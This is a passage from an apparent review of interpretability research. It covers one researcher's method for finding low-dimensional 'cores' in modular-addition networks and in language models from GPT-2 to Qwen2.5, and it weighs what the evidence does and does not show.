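For addition modulo 53, he fitted a matrix that takes the core's activations for each sum to those for the next sum. Early in training, its eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle. They moved onto the circle when the networks learned to generalise, which means the matrix had become a set of rotations. This happened in all three networks, and he hadn't set up the method to look for waves.

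The result depends on theory more than it seems to. The sum returns to its starting value after 53 steps, so any matrix that correctly moves every sum to the next one must also return each state in the core to its starting point. Its eigenvalues must therefore lie on the unit circle, even if the network uses a lookup table with a separate direction for each sum. Stronger evidence for waves is that the core initially had only about 15 dimensions, because such a table would need many more. After long training the core had about 50 dimensions, and the eigenvalues alone could no longer distinguish waves from a table.

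Schiffman's networks may also help to explain the ones that Zhong and colleagues set aside. His had two layers, and only about a tenth of the two-layer networks in the earlier study had circular embeddings. Schiffman looked for rotations in the second layer instead of the embeddings. If his networks resemble the earlier ones, some networks without circles in their embeddings may form circles in a later layer. Three networks with different training settings can't establish this, but researchers could easily check it by applying his method to the unexplained networks.

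Schiffman also studied six language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. In each, a single direction controlled whether the model produced a singular or plural verb. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing this direction in one model lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Sentences' positions along the direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between models in the GPT-2 family, and at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families.

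A harder task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The method needed two cores for this, one at the repeated name and one at the last word, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. Schiffman fitted a matrix that predicts how the second core responds to a change in the first. A matrix fitted to the same model explained 77 per cent of the response on average, and one fitted to another model explained 60 per cent.

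The similarity across models suggests that these cores aren't accidents of a single training run. It supports one part of the simplicity explanation, that training repeatedly leads to the same solutions. But it doesn't show that most of a language model's important structure is familiar, because Schiffman chose the tasks. For the verbs, he measured the scores of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was", so whatever the method found was likely to concern singular and plural.

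He acknowledges that finding a core in a model with many abilities requires a precise hypothesis about what to look for. If nobody suspects a mechanism, researchers don't know which outputs to measure. They would have to try many, including some as odd as the letter a in the first and fifteenth words, and then repeat the successful tests on new data to rule out chance.
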